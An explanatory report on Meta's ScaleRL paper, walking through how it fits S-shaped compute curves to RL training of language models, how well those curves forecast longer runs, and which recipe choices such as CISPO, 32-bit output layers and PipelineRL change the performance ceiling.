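# Meta's ScaleRL paper, "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs"

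## What did the paper set out to measure, and how?

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage has traditionally used nearly all the computing power, or compute. Post-training then shapes the model for use. One post-training method, reinforcement learning (RL), has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it based on how well it does. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how a model improves as developers use more compute for RL, and whether they can predict the rest of a training run from its early part.

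The nine authors came from Meta, the University of Texas at Austin, University College London, UC Berkeley, Harvard and the start-up Periodic Labs, though nearly all did the work at Meta. They released the paper in October 2025 and gave an oral presentation of it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The proceedings use a different form of first author Khatri's name, so some later work cites the paper as Devvrit and colleagues (2026).

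The study concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. The method suits mathematics problems with known solutions and code that can be tested. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term to work on Tülu 3, an open language model, in autumn 2024, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model with making the method famous.

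### A scaling law for one stage and none for the other

Pre-training has scaling laws. Researchers train several small models, plot each model's prediction error against the compute used to train it, and find that the points lie close to a smooth curve. They extend the curve to estimate the error of a far larger run. Khatri and colleagues cite two well-known studies of this kind, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. These estimates are very useful because a developer gets one attempt at a big pre-training run and has to choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand.

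Nothing comparable existed for RL. The field had new algorithms, such as DAPO, and reports on how companies had trained particular models, such as Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax's M1. Each described what had worked for one model at one budget. Khatri and colleagues call the state of the subject "more art than science". They worry that short comparisons can favor the wrong method, since one that leads after a day of training may level off below a slower one. Without a way to extrapolate, the only safe test is to run every candidate to the end, which most academic groups cannot afford.

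Others had noticed the same gap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) says its author knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training, only of charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek showing accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute or training steps. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Lambert recalled that his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI had called their main reasoning channel "scaling-rl" all year because they knew how much the first clear piece of work would matter. Part of the gap remained in 2026, when *IsoCompute Playbook*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, described the rules for dividing up RL compute as poorly understood compared with those for pre-training.

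Meanwhile, RL budgets were growing quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a pre-trained model. They report that this took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) DeepSeek's documents support this figure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 512 GPUs running for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training the underlying model. Epoch AI, using outside estimates, had estimated that RL training for the closely related R1 cost about 20% as much as its pre-training, so the share varies considerably with the source and the unit used.

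The other headline figure is a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. OpenAI (2025) wrote of "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, which means ten times, not necessarily more. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to RL compute alone, because OpenAI's chart shows the earliest version of o1 scoring around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, with about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little training in total would be unlikely to score that high. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

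### One training step

Each prompt is a mathematics problem, and the model writes 16 separate attempts at it, called rollouts, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Each rollout consists of reasoning, usually capped at 12,288 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by a solution of up to 2,048 tokens. A checking program ignores the reasoning and compares the final answer with the known one, assigning a reward of +1 if they match and −1 if they do not.

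The raw reward says little by itself, because a correct answer to an easy problem is no great achievement. What drives the learning is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the 16 rollouts

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The rewards add up to 4 − 12 = −8, so the mean is −0.5. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and each wrong one has −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. The 16 advantages sum to zero.

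Many methods then divide by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, here about 0.87, which turns the two values into roughly 1.73 and −0.58. In general, if a fraction p of the rollouts is correct, a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). This gives rare successes extra weight. With 1 correct rollout in 16, that rollout's advantage is 3.87, more than twice that of each correct rollout in the first example. Khatri and colleagues compared several choices, including whether to divide at all and whether to use the standard deviation of one prompt's rewards or of the whole batch.

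In the last step, the training software updates the model's parameters slightly, making tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in the other rollouts less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed attempt becomes less probable along with the mistake that caused the failure. Such errors tend to average out only over many rollouts. In the standard setup, each update uses 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts.

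This scheme comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. GRPO uses the group's average to estimate how well an attempt should go, whereas earlier methods used a second, learned model. Khatri and colleagues took a close relative of GRPO as their baseline, without GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model. They also adopted DAPO's looser upper limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability.

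If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each reward equals the mean (+1 or −1), so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that prompt, although the GPUs have done the full work of writing 16 long answers. Problems that are far too hard cause this waste from the start of training, and problems that become too easy add to it as the model improves.

### Why the rollouts are always slightly out of date

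Generating rollouts takes much more hardware than training on them. In the standard run, 64 GPUs (the generators) only produce rollouts, while 16 others (the trainers) compute the updates and send the new parameters back to the generators.

Interconnects illustrates the timing problem with a model that is given eight questions at once. Some answers finish early while one takes much longer, and if the system has to wait for the last answer before it starts on new questions, expensive GPUs sit idle. So engineers let the two groups of GPUs run without taking strict turns, and accept that the trainers will often work on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. This is called off-policy training, where "policy" is the RL term for the model in its role of choosing what to do next.

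How old the rollouts get depends on the setup. In one common scheme, the generators produce enough rollouts for eight updates at once, which means 6,144 rollouts from 384 prompts. The first update uses rollouts from the current model, while the eighth uses rollouts generated seven updates earlier.

To correct for this, the training software computes an importance-sampling ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, and the token counts for a quarter more because the current model would have produced it more often. Ratios far from 1 can make an update erratic, and training methods differ largely in how they limit them. The ratio can also stray from 1 when the generator and trainer hold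 identical parameters, because they run different software with small numerical differences.

### The setup

Most of the experiments use a dense model with 8 billion parameters, which uses all of its parameters to process each token. Khatri and colleagues do not name the model, which makes exact replication harder. Before any RL, they gave it supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. This covered about 32 billion tokens in roughly four passes over a collection of reasoning traces. They had already removed trivial prompts, overlong solutions and material overlapping with the AIME and MATH-500 benchmarks from the collection.

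The RL problems come from Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out a random 1,000 for validation and trained on the rest, repeating them as needed. At 48 prompts a step, one pass takes a little over 1,000 steps, or around 1,500 GPU-hours, so more compute in this study mostly means more passes over the same problems. Lambert regarded the single dataset as a limitation. In his group's experience, 8-billion-parameter models can solve most problems of this kind after simple fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and he wanted to see the trends reproduced on other data.

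Every 100 steps, the model attempts each of the 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. Its pass rate is the share of correct rollouts, which runs from 0 to 1, unlike the training reward. Khatri and colleagues plot the pass rate against GPU-hours and fit an S-shaped curve. One of the curve's parameters estimates the ceiling the run is approaching, and the others describe how quickly it gets there. The researchers measured progress mainly on problems held out from the training set rather than on outside benchmarks, both to follow pre-training practice and because they doubted that benchmark scores are the right thing to extrapolate. The curves therefore describe progress on problems much like the training ones. The paper also reports benchmark results, but its forecasts are for the held-out problems.

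A standard run used 80 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The GB200 is newer and much faster than the H800 that DeepSeek used, so 100,000 GPU-hours here represent considerably more computation than DeepSeek's 100,000.

### Three stages

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice in the baseline at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on 80 GPUs. They stopped there because the baseline itself became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its rollouts were hitting the length limit before finishing. When a change proved stable, they extended the run.

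They then combined the best options into one recipe, ScaleRL, and tested it with leave-one-out runs. Each run returned one component to its baseline setting and kept the rest of the recipe. If performance dropped, the component was still helping when combined with all the others. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, a little over eight days on 80 GPUs. To test whether the curve could predict performance, they fitted it to the first 8,000 hours and compared its forecast with the results from the second 8,000.

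The largest runs used the recipe for between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. In these runs, Khatri and colleagues varied the scale of training, with larger batches, longer answers, a mix of mathematics and code, and a bigger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from November 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. The longest run in the study was therefore close in GPU-hours to the production RL run of a released model.

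Khatri and colleagues conclude that training methods differ in the performance ceiling they approach, and that a method that looks better with little compute can turn out worse with more. They also find that many of the details practitioners argue over mainly affect how efficiently a run approaches its ceiling, with little effect on the ceiling itself. Stable recipes follow predictable curves, they report, so researchers can judge a method from a shorter run. ScaleRL, which combines only existing techniques, outperformed the established recipes they tested, and its performance stayed close to the forecast in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

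## How does the curve work, and how well did it predict longer runs?

To forecast a training run, Khatri and colleagues fit this formula to its measured pass rates:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate on the held-out problems after that much compute. R_0 is the pass rate before RL begins. A is the ceiling, or asymptote, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its gain from R_0 to A. B is the efficiency exponent, which sets how steeply the curve rises.

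The total gain on offer is A − R_0. The rest of the formula gives the fraction of that gain achieved so far, which we can call q:

q = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.25 and has a ceiling of 0.65, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and a B of 2. At 2,500 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 1, so q is 0.5 and the pass rate is 0.45. At 5,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so q is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the pass rate is 0.57. That doubling of compute adds 0.12, the next adds about 0.06, and the one after that adds less than 0.02.

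The curve is a symmetrical S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses an equivalent form of the curve, a logistic function of log compute.

### What sets the speed of improvement

The name "efficiency exponent" suggests that B measures how fast a run improves, but B is only part of the answer. Rearranging the definition of q gives q/(1 − q) = (C/C_mid)^B. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope B:

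ln(q/(1 − q)) = B · (ln C − ln C_mid)

Differentiating both sides with respect to ln C gives a rate of change in q of B·q·(1 − q). Multiplying by the total gain gives the slope of the pass rate against log compute:

slope = (A − R_0) · B · q · (1 − q)

The slope therefore depends on the size of the gain, how much of it the run has already made, and B. The term q·(1 − q) peaks at 0.25 when the run has made half its gain, then falls to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%.

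A higher B means a faster run only if the other values are similar. Suppose two runs both have a total gain of 0.40 and a B of 2, but the first has its midpoint at 2,500 GPU-hours and the second at 10,000. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the first run has made 98% of its gain and has a slope of 0.012. The second has made 80% of its gain and has a slope of 0.128, more than ten times as steep. Even with a B of 1.5, the second run would have a slope of about 0.116.

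C_mid also depends on the hardware and software. If a faster system did the same training in half the GPU-hours, C_mid would halve while A and B stayed the same. Wolfe notes in the survey *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that RL training time varies substantially between software frameworks, so a midpoint measured on Meta's system is a poor guide to the midpoint on another.

### The link with pre-training's power laws

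Pre-training researchers usually fit power laws, and the S-curve becomes one when compute is far above the midpoint. In that region (C_mid/C)^B is small, and for any small number x, 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x. This gives

R(C) ≈ R_0 + (A − R_0) · (1 − (C_mid/C)^B) = A − D/C^B

where D = (A − R_0) · C_mid^B, a constant for the run. The term D/C^B is the distance left to the ceiling, and each doubling of compute divides it by 2^B. If B is 2, a quarter of the distance remains after each doubling. If B is 1.70, about 31% remains.

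The two formulas differ at low compute. As C shrinks, D/C^B grows without limit and the power law eventually gives pass rates below zero, so fitting it requires discarding the early part of the run. The S-curve starts at R_0 and can use more of the data, which matters because even the longest run supplied only about 75 points for fitting. Khatri and colleagues also found the S-curve more stable, whereas power laws fitted to different parts of that run gave quite different ceilings.

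### Fitting the curve

The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about one pass through the training problems. During this period the pass rate climbs quickly, in almost a straight line, and it follows the S-curve only afterwards. Less stable recipes can also stall early. The cutoff is a rule of thumb. Later cutoffs left too few points to fit, and earlier ones often let in noise.

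Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and C_mid together, probably because a higher ceiling (A) and a later midpoint (C_mid) offset each other early in a run. Far below the midpoint, the formula reduces to R_0 + (A − R_0)·(C/C_mid)^B. If B is 2, for example, doubling the total gain, A − R_0, and multiplying C_mid by 1.41 leaves the early curve unchanged. The data can separate the two effects only once the curve starts to bend.

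So they search a grid of 71 values of A, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid, from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of the 7,100 pairs, standard software finds the best B, and they keep the combination with the smallest total squared error. No fit can return a ceiling, A, above 0.800, but the ceilings they report for their large runs are between 0.585 and 0.710.

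### How steady are the fitted values?

RL runs vary even with the same recipe. To measure this variation, Khatri and colleagues trained the standard 8B setup three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the researchers adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Three runs is a small sample, and a margin from one setup is only a rough guide to others.

The researchers give no error margin for B, because its uncertainty may depend on the ceiling fitted with it. If two recipes' ceilings are within 0.02 of each other, they refit both curves using the average of the two ceilings and then compare the values of B.

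They also checked whether the answer depends on which part of a run they use. For the 8B run of 100,000 GPU-hours, four choices gave these results:

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling (A) | Efficiency exponent (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | 1.56 |

The three fits that end at 50,000 GPU-hours show that the early points hardly affect the curve in a stable run. Only the fit to the whole run shows the effect of later data. Its ceiling is 0.010 higher, which is within the margin, and its B is noticeably lower. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to another training method. There, removing the last 30% of a run's data lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6%.

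### The forecasts

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by using the beginning of a run to forecast the rest of it, with the same model and recipe throughout. In pre-training, by contrast, researchers use small models to predict a large one. Wolfe makes the same distinction, noting that the curve can only show what would happen if a particular run continued. A developer therefore has to start training the large model before extrapolating its results, and the 8B model's curve gives no forecast for Llama-4 Scout.

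The longest test used the 8B model with larger batches than the standard 768 rollouts. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and ran the model to 100,000. For Scout, the mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and ran to 45,000. For the leave-one-out runs and the three repeats of the standard recipe, they fitted it to the first 8,000 and ran to 16,000. They also checked runs with longer answers, other batch sizes, and a mix of mathematics and code, generally fitting the curve to the first half of the compute.

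According to the ScaleRL paper, the later points lay close to the forecast in all of these tests. Interconnects describes the fits as using a quarter of the compute to predict the rest, but these tests used half for the main 8B runs and a little over a third for Scout.

The forecasts hold only while training stays stable. With a ceiling above the starting point and a positive B, the formula always rises, so it cannot describe a run that gets worse. One established recipe in the study, based on DeepSeek's use of GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its rollouts hit the length limit. A curve fitted to the stable early part of that run would have shown continued improvement.

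### How much was left to predict?

A forecast is easy if the run has already made most of its gain. This report's calculation, which is not in the paper, uses Khatri and colleagues' formula and fitted values to find how far up the curve each run was when the fitting stopped.

The large 8B run had a midpoint, C_mid, of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. At 50,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.218, which raised to the power 1.70 is 0.075. So q, the share of the total gain reached, is 1/1.075, or 93%. At 100,000 GPU-hours it is about 98%. The curve therefore predicted that the second 50,000 GPU-hours would add just under 5% of the total gain. The total gain cannot exceed the ceiling of 0.645, so the predicted rise in pass rate was at most about 0.03.

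| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Share of gain when fitting stopped | Share of gain at end of run | Largest possible forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 93% at 50,000 | 98% at 100,000 | 0.03 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 90% at 16,000 | 98% at 45,000 | 0.06 |
| 8B, standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 90% at 8,000 | 97% at 16,000 | 0.04 |

The last column assumes a starting pass rate of zero. The real rises were probably smaller, because the 8B model had already trained on billions of tokens of worked reasoning before RL. If all three runs had started at 0.3, for instance, the forecast rises would have been about 0.016 for the large 8B run, 0.033 for Scout and 0.022 for the standard recipe.

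These numbers are small compared with a margin of 0.02. The run of 100,000 GPU-hours is the largest, but it is the weakest test of the three, because a forecast of no improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have differed from the curve's by at most 0.03. Scout is the strongest test, with a rise of up to three times the margin.

The comparison is a little harsh, because the 0.02 describes how much the ceiling varies between runs, whereas each forecast is for a single run. Within a run, every evaluation uses 16,000 rollouts, which keeps the random error from sampling answers below about 0.004, so a rise of 0.03 would show up clearly.

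The tests can also show whether improvement slows down when the curve predicts it will. If the large 8B run had kept the slope that its fitted curve has at 50,000 GPU-hours, it would have gained up to 0.05 by the end, compared with the curve's 0.03. For Scout, the same calculation gives up to 0.11, compared with 0.06. The Scout run is therefore a much better test of the predicted slowdown than the 8B run.

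The part of a run used for fitting may not show whether an S-curve or a straight line against log compute is the better description. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the two were often nearly indistinguishable over that range in shorter runs on other models.

The tests are decent evidence that once a stable run has begun to level off, it will keep doing so as the curve predicts. They are much weaker evidence for forecasts made earlier in a run, before it starts to level off, and researchers have since questioned how far to trust the predicted ceiling.

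### Choosing between recipes

Khatri and colleagues were more interested in finding which recipes are worth a long run than in predicting one recipe's final score. A few points can matter a great deal when choosing between recipes.

Two hypothetical recipes both start at 0.20 with a B of 2. The quick one has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 5,000. At 4,000 GPU-hours the quick recipe leads by 0.48 to 0.38, and anyone who stopped there and compared scores would choose it. The slow recipe overtakes it at about 8,300 GPU-hours and leads by 0.61 to 0.54 at 16,000. If the developer can estimate both ceilings early enough from the fitted curves, they can choose correctly without finishing both runs.

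This is why Khatri and colleagues rank recipes by ceiling first and by efficiency second. A slow recipe with a high ceiling needs more compute, but according to their conference slides, more training cannot make up for a low ceiling. Stopping each recipe's run at 8,000 GPU-hours instead of 16,000 also frees 80 GPUs for about four days.

Interconnects also says the curves are mainly useful for comparing design choices. In RL, unlike in pre-training, a developer can start several candidate runs and use the curves to decide which one to continue.

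Ranking recipes early relies more on extrapolation than the forecasting tests did. In the imaginary example, the slow recipe has made only 39% of its gain at 4,000 GPU-hours, so its ceiling would be hard to estimate. The study's first comparisons stopped at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, when a run with the standard recipe's fitted values would have made 65% to 70% of its gain. In the three main tests, the fitting stopped at 90% or more. The leave-one-out runs let Khatri and colleagues recheck their early choices on nearly complete curves.

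## Which training choices raise the ceiling, and which only speed the climb?

Khatri and colleagues applied the same order of priority, ceiling first and efficiency second, when they chose the eight parts of ScaleRL.

### The parts of the recipe

In PipelineRL, a scheme from the software company ServiceNow, the generators run continuously instead of writing the rollouts for eight updates at a time, as they do in the older, alternating scheme. The trainers send over new parameters after every update, and the generators continue their half-written answers with the new model, so several versions of the model may write one long answer. ScaleRL makes the trainers wait if they get 8 steps ahead. Interconnects puts the throughput gain at more than fourfold over standard setups.

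ScaleRL leaves a prompt out of the loss average if all 16 of its rollouts earn the same reward. If this happens to 12 of the 48 prompts in a batch, ScaleRL averages over the other 36, so each of those counts a third more. It also permanently drops a prompt once the model's pass rate on it reaches 0.9, on the assumption that an easy problem usually stays easy.

GRPO gives every rollout equal weight, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. ScaleRL averages by prompt, so all the tokens written for one prompt count equally. It also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With 16 rollouts per prompt, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation would give a prompt's only correct rollout about 2.2 times the advantage of a correct rollout from a prompt with 4 correct. Using the batch's standard deviation reduces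 that ratio to 1.25.

To limit overlong reasoning, the software interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a message that time is up, and the model then writes its final answer. The baseline already included this step.

The 32-bit fix applies to the model's output layer, which scores every possible next token. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent scores between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the generator and the trainer round a rare token's score one step apart, its importance-sampling ratio is off by about 13% even though their parameters are identical. ScaleRL computes this layer in 32-bit in both the generator and the trainer, which makes the rounding errors negligible. MiniMax introduced the fix for its M1 model.

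### One token under DAPO and CISPO

The remaining part is the loss function, CISPO, also from MiniMax. For a token with importance-sampling ratio r, advantage Â and probability p under the model in training, the two objectives are:

DAPO: min(r · Â, clip(r, 0.8, 1.26) · Â)

CISPO: min(r, cap) · Â · log p

"Clip" limits r to the range 0.8 to 1.26. CISPO treats min(r, cap) as a constant when computing the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters.

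Take a token from a correct rollout whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.03 since the generator wrote it. Its ratio is 1.5. DAPO's expression is then stuck at 1.26 · Â, and a small change in the token's probability does not alter it, so the gradient is zero and the token drops out of the update. Under CISPO the token still contributes, with a weight of 1.5. The cap matters only for extreme ratios. With a cap of 5, the weights are:

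| Ratio, with a positive advantage | Weight under DAPO | Weight under CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 |

DAPO's upper limit has no effect on tokens in wrong answers, so a token with a ratio of 8 keeps its full weight of 8, while CISPO caps the weight at 5.

DAPO's upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one doesn't affect tokens that were already very probable. A token that starts at 0.9 can rise to at most 1, a ratio of 1.11. The limit affects only rarer tokens, which may include the words that open a new line of reasoning. For this reason, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a CISPO-style loss to train a trillion-parameter model directly from pre-training, when step-by-step reasoning is still improbable.

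GRPO works like DAPO with a tighter upper limit, usually 1.2. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole rollout, so it keeps or drops all of a rollout's tokens together.

### Changing one part at a time

In the short runs that changed a single part of the baseline, 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO and GSPO both finished well above DAPO, with CISPO slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Dropping prompts with identical rewards and retiring easy prompts each raised the ceiling. Of three ways to average the loss, averaging by prompt gave the highest ceiling. The method of normalizing advantages made little difference. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as the alternating scheme, but much sooner.

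As Khatri and colleagues raised DAPO's upper clipping limit, the performance ceiling rose and then fell. This surprised them because most settings of this kind change only the speed of training. CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was also robust to small changes in its clipping limits once they had found the right order of magnitude, but several of its runs collapsed midway. Restarting from a saved copy of the model fixed the 8B runs but not the Scout runs.

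I would not read the 0.52 as a firm limit on what the method could reach.

The short runs ended at about the point where the baseline breaks down. Runs stayed stable to about 6,000 GPU-hours with 32-bit precision and about 7,000 with CISPO. A run that is starting to break down flattens early, so the curve fitted to it has a low ceiling.

### Taking one part away

By contrast, the ceilings in the leave-one-out runs, which took 16,000 GPU-hours each, all fell within the 0.02 margin. Khatri and colleagues list seven variants. Six each went back to one earlier choice, which was the alternating scheme, the DAPO loss, lower precision, averaging by rollout, prompt-level normalization or the unfiltered batch. The seventh replaced forced endings with a penalty for long answers. None of them brought back the retired prompts.

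The remaining difference between CISPO and DAPO was mostly in efficiency. With a shared ceiling, B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If both runs had the standard recipe's midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, CISPO would reach 90% of its gain by about 7,600 GPU-hours and DAPO by about 8,800. DAPO would need 16% more compute, so CISPO offers a useful saving but is hardly a different class of method.

The paper is inconsistent about which choices change the ceiling. In the abstract, Khatri and colleagues say that the off-policy method and the curriculum (retiring easy prompts) mainly affect efficiency. But in the body they credit the curriculum with a higher ceiling, and in an appendix they write that PipelineRL, their off-policy method, shifts the ceiling as "very few axes" do. Their conference slides list both under efficiency again and list CISPO and 32-bit precision as raising the ceiling,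 although neither did so in the leave-one-out runs.

The results conflict mostly because the experiments started from different recipes. Several changes raised the fitted ceiling of a fragile baseline, but no single change tested on the finished recipe made a clear difference to its ceiling. This is probably because the changes address overlapping problems. For example, a rounding error of 13% can push a token's ratio from 1.15 to 1.30, which exceeds DAPO's limit and removes the token from the update. Under CISPO, the same error only slightly changes the token's weight, so better precision helps less once CISPO is in place. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* nonetheless cites the study for the stronger claim that CISPO has the best asymptotic performance of the past year's algorithms.

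Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping the parts that look redundant, because they can add stability in other settings. When they repeated the precision test on Scout, the run with the 32-bit fix did better. That comparison is a single pair of runs testing one part, but Tang and colleagues report something similar at a trillion parameters, where using 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer and part of the attention mechanism ended sudden spikes in the loss. A well-tuned DAPO can reach a ceiling similar to CISPO's, so the case for CISPO is that it needs less tuning.

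CISPO's reported stability may depend on the model it starts from. When Tang and colleagues compared the four losses on a 104-billion-parameter model, CISPO learned faster than DAPO, and DAPO faster than GRPO, but the faster losses were also less stable. GSPO avoided collapse but gave the model little incentive to write longer reasoning. Their training also crashed without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a penalty ScaleRL does not use. Their starting model had no supervised training on reasoning, whereas ScaleRL's 8B model had already been trained to imitate billions of tokens of it. After they fine-tuned their base model on shortened solutions from the first round of RL, training stayed stable without the penalty.

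Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of rollouts that hit the length limit as an early sign of trouble. At the standard batch size, when 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the limit, performance typically declined and did not recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training on the 8B model, and below 2% throughout training on Scout.

### Against the established recipes

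Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with four complete recipes, which they rebuilt on their own system:

| Recipe | Loss | Generators and trainers | Loss averaged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO | Alternating | Rollout |
| DAPO | DAPO | Alternating | Prompt |
| Magistral | DAPO | PipelineRL | Prompt |
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | Alternating | Prompt |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | PipelineRL | Prompt |

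ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. MiniMax's recipe is the most similar to it, since both use 32-bit precision and drop prompts whose responses all get the same reward. MiniMax's longer run, like ScaleRL's, stayed close to its forecast. The GRPO run became too unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours to approach its fitted ceiling.

The rebuilt recipes differ from the originals. The original DAPO replaces prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward until the batch is full, which would have left some generators idle on Meta's system. Khatri and colleagues instead started with 1,280 rollouts and dropped those from such prompts, leaving more than ScaleRL's 768. They think the larger batch, if anything, favored DAPO. That is plausible for the ceiling, though larger batches slowed early progress in their tests.

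A bigger problem is that the researchers chose ScaleRL's parts using the same 8B model and held-out problems on which they then compared it with rival recipes. Other teams had developed those recipes with different models and data. ScaleRL's lead is therefore good evidence that it works better in this setup, but weaker evidence that it would win elsewhere.

None of the five recipes uses a critic either. A critic is a separate model that older methods such as PPO train to estimate how well an attempt is going. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, including simple control tasks as well as language models. PPO generally led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, at 1,024 rollouts per batch, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic and matched the others. For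 agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led at 128 rollouts and GRPO matched it by 2,048, but these terminal results come from only one run per setting.

Their explanation is that a critic and a large batch both reduce noise, so a large batch makes the critic less useful but doesn't remove any bias in its estimates. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks, so a ranking from single-answer mathematics at 768 rollouts may not hold for long tasks with many steps.

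Developers have adopted parts of ScaleRL without repeating the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a configuration for TRL, an open training library, that combines CISPO with batch-level normalization, and credits its cap of 5 to the ScaleRL paper. The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) use CISPO with a cap of 4, drop groups with identical rewards and limit how stale rollouts can get. They do not divide advantages by a standard deviation, which fits the finding that the choice of advantage normalization matters little.

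### What more scale does

Changes of scale moved the ceiling more than any part did in the leave-one-out runs. These are the fitted values, with batch sizes in rollouts:

| Setup | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Outputs of up to 32k tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
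| 8 rollouts per prompt | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 24 rollouts per prompt | 3,054 | 2.22 | 0.590 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

In one passage, Khatri and colleagues describe the largest batch as 2,048 prompts, but they almost certainly meant 2,048 rollouts, or 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Elsewhere they list it beside the standard 768, which counts rollouts, and call it about 2.5 times larger. A batch of 2,048 prompts would be 43 times larger. Each of the run's 7,400 steps took about 13.5 GPU-hours, nine times as many as a standard step. That is far less than 43 times, and although it is more than the larger batch alone would explain, the answers in this run were also longer.

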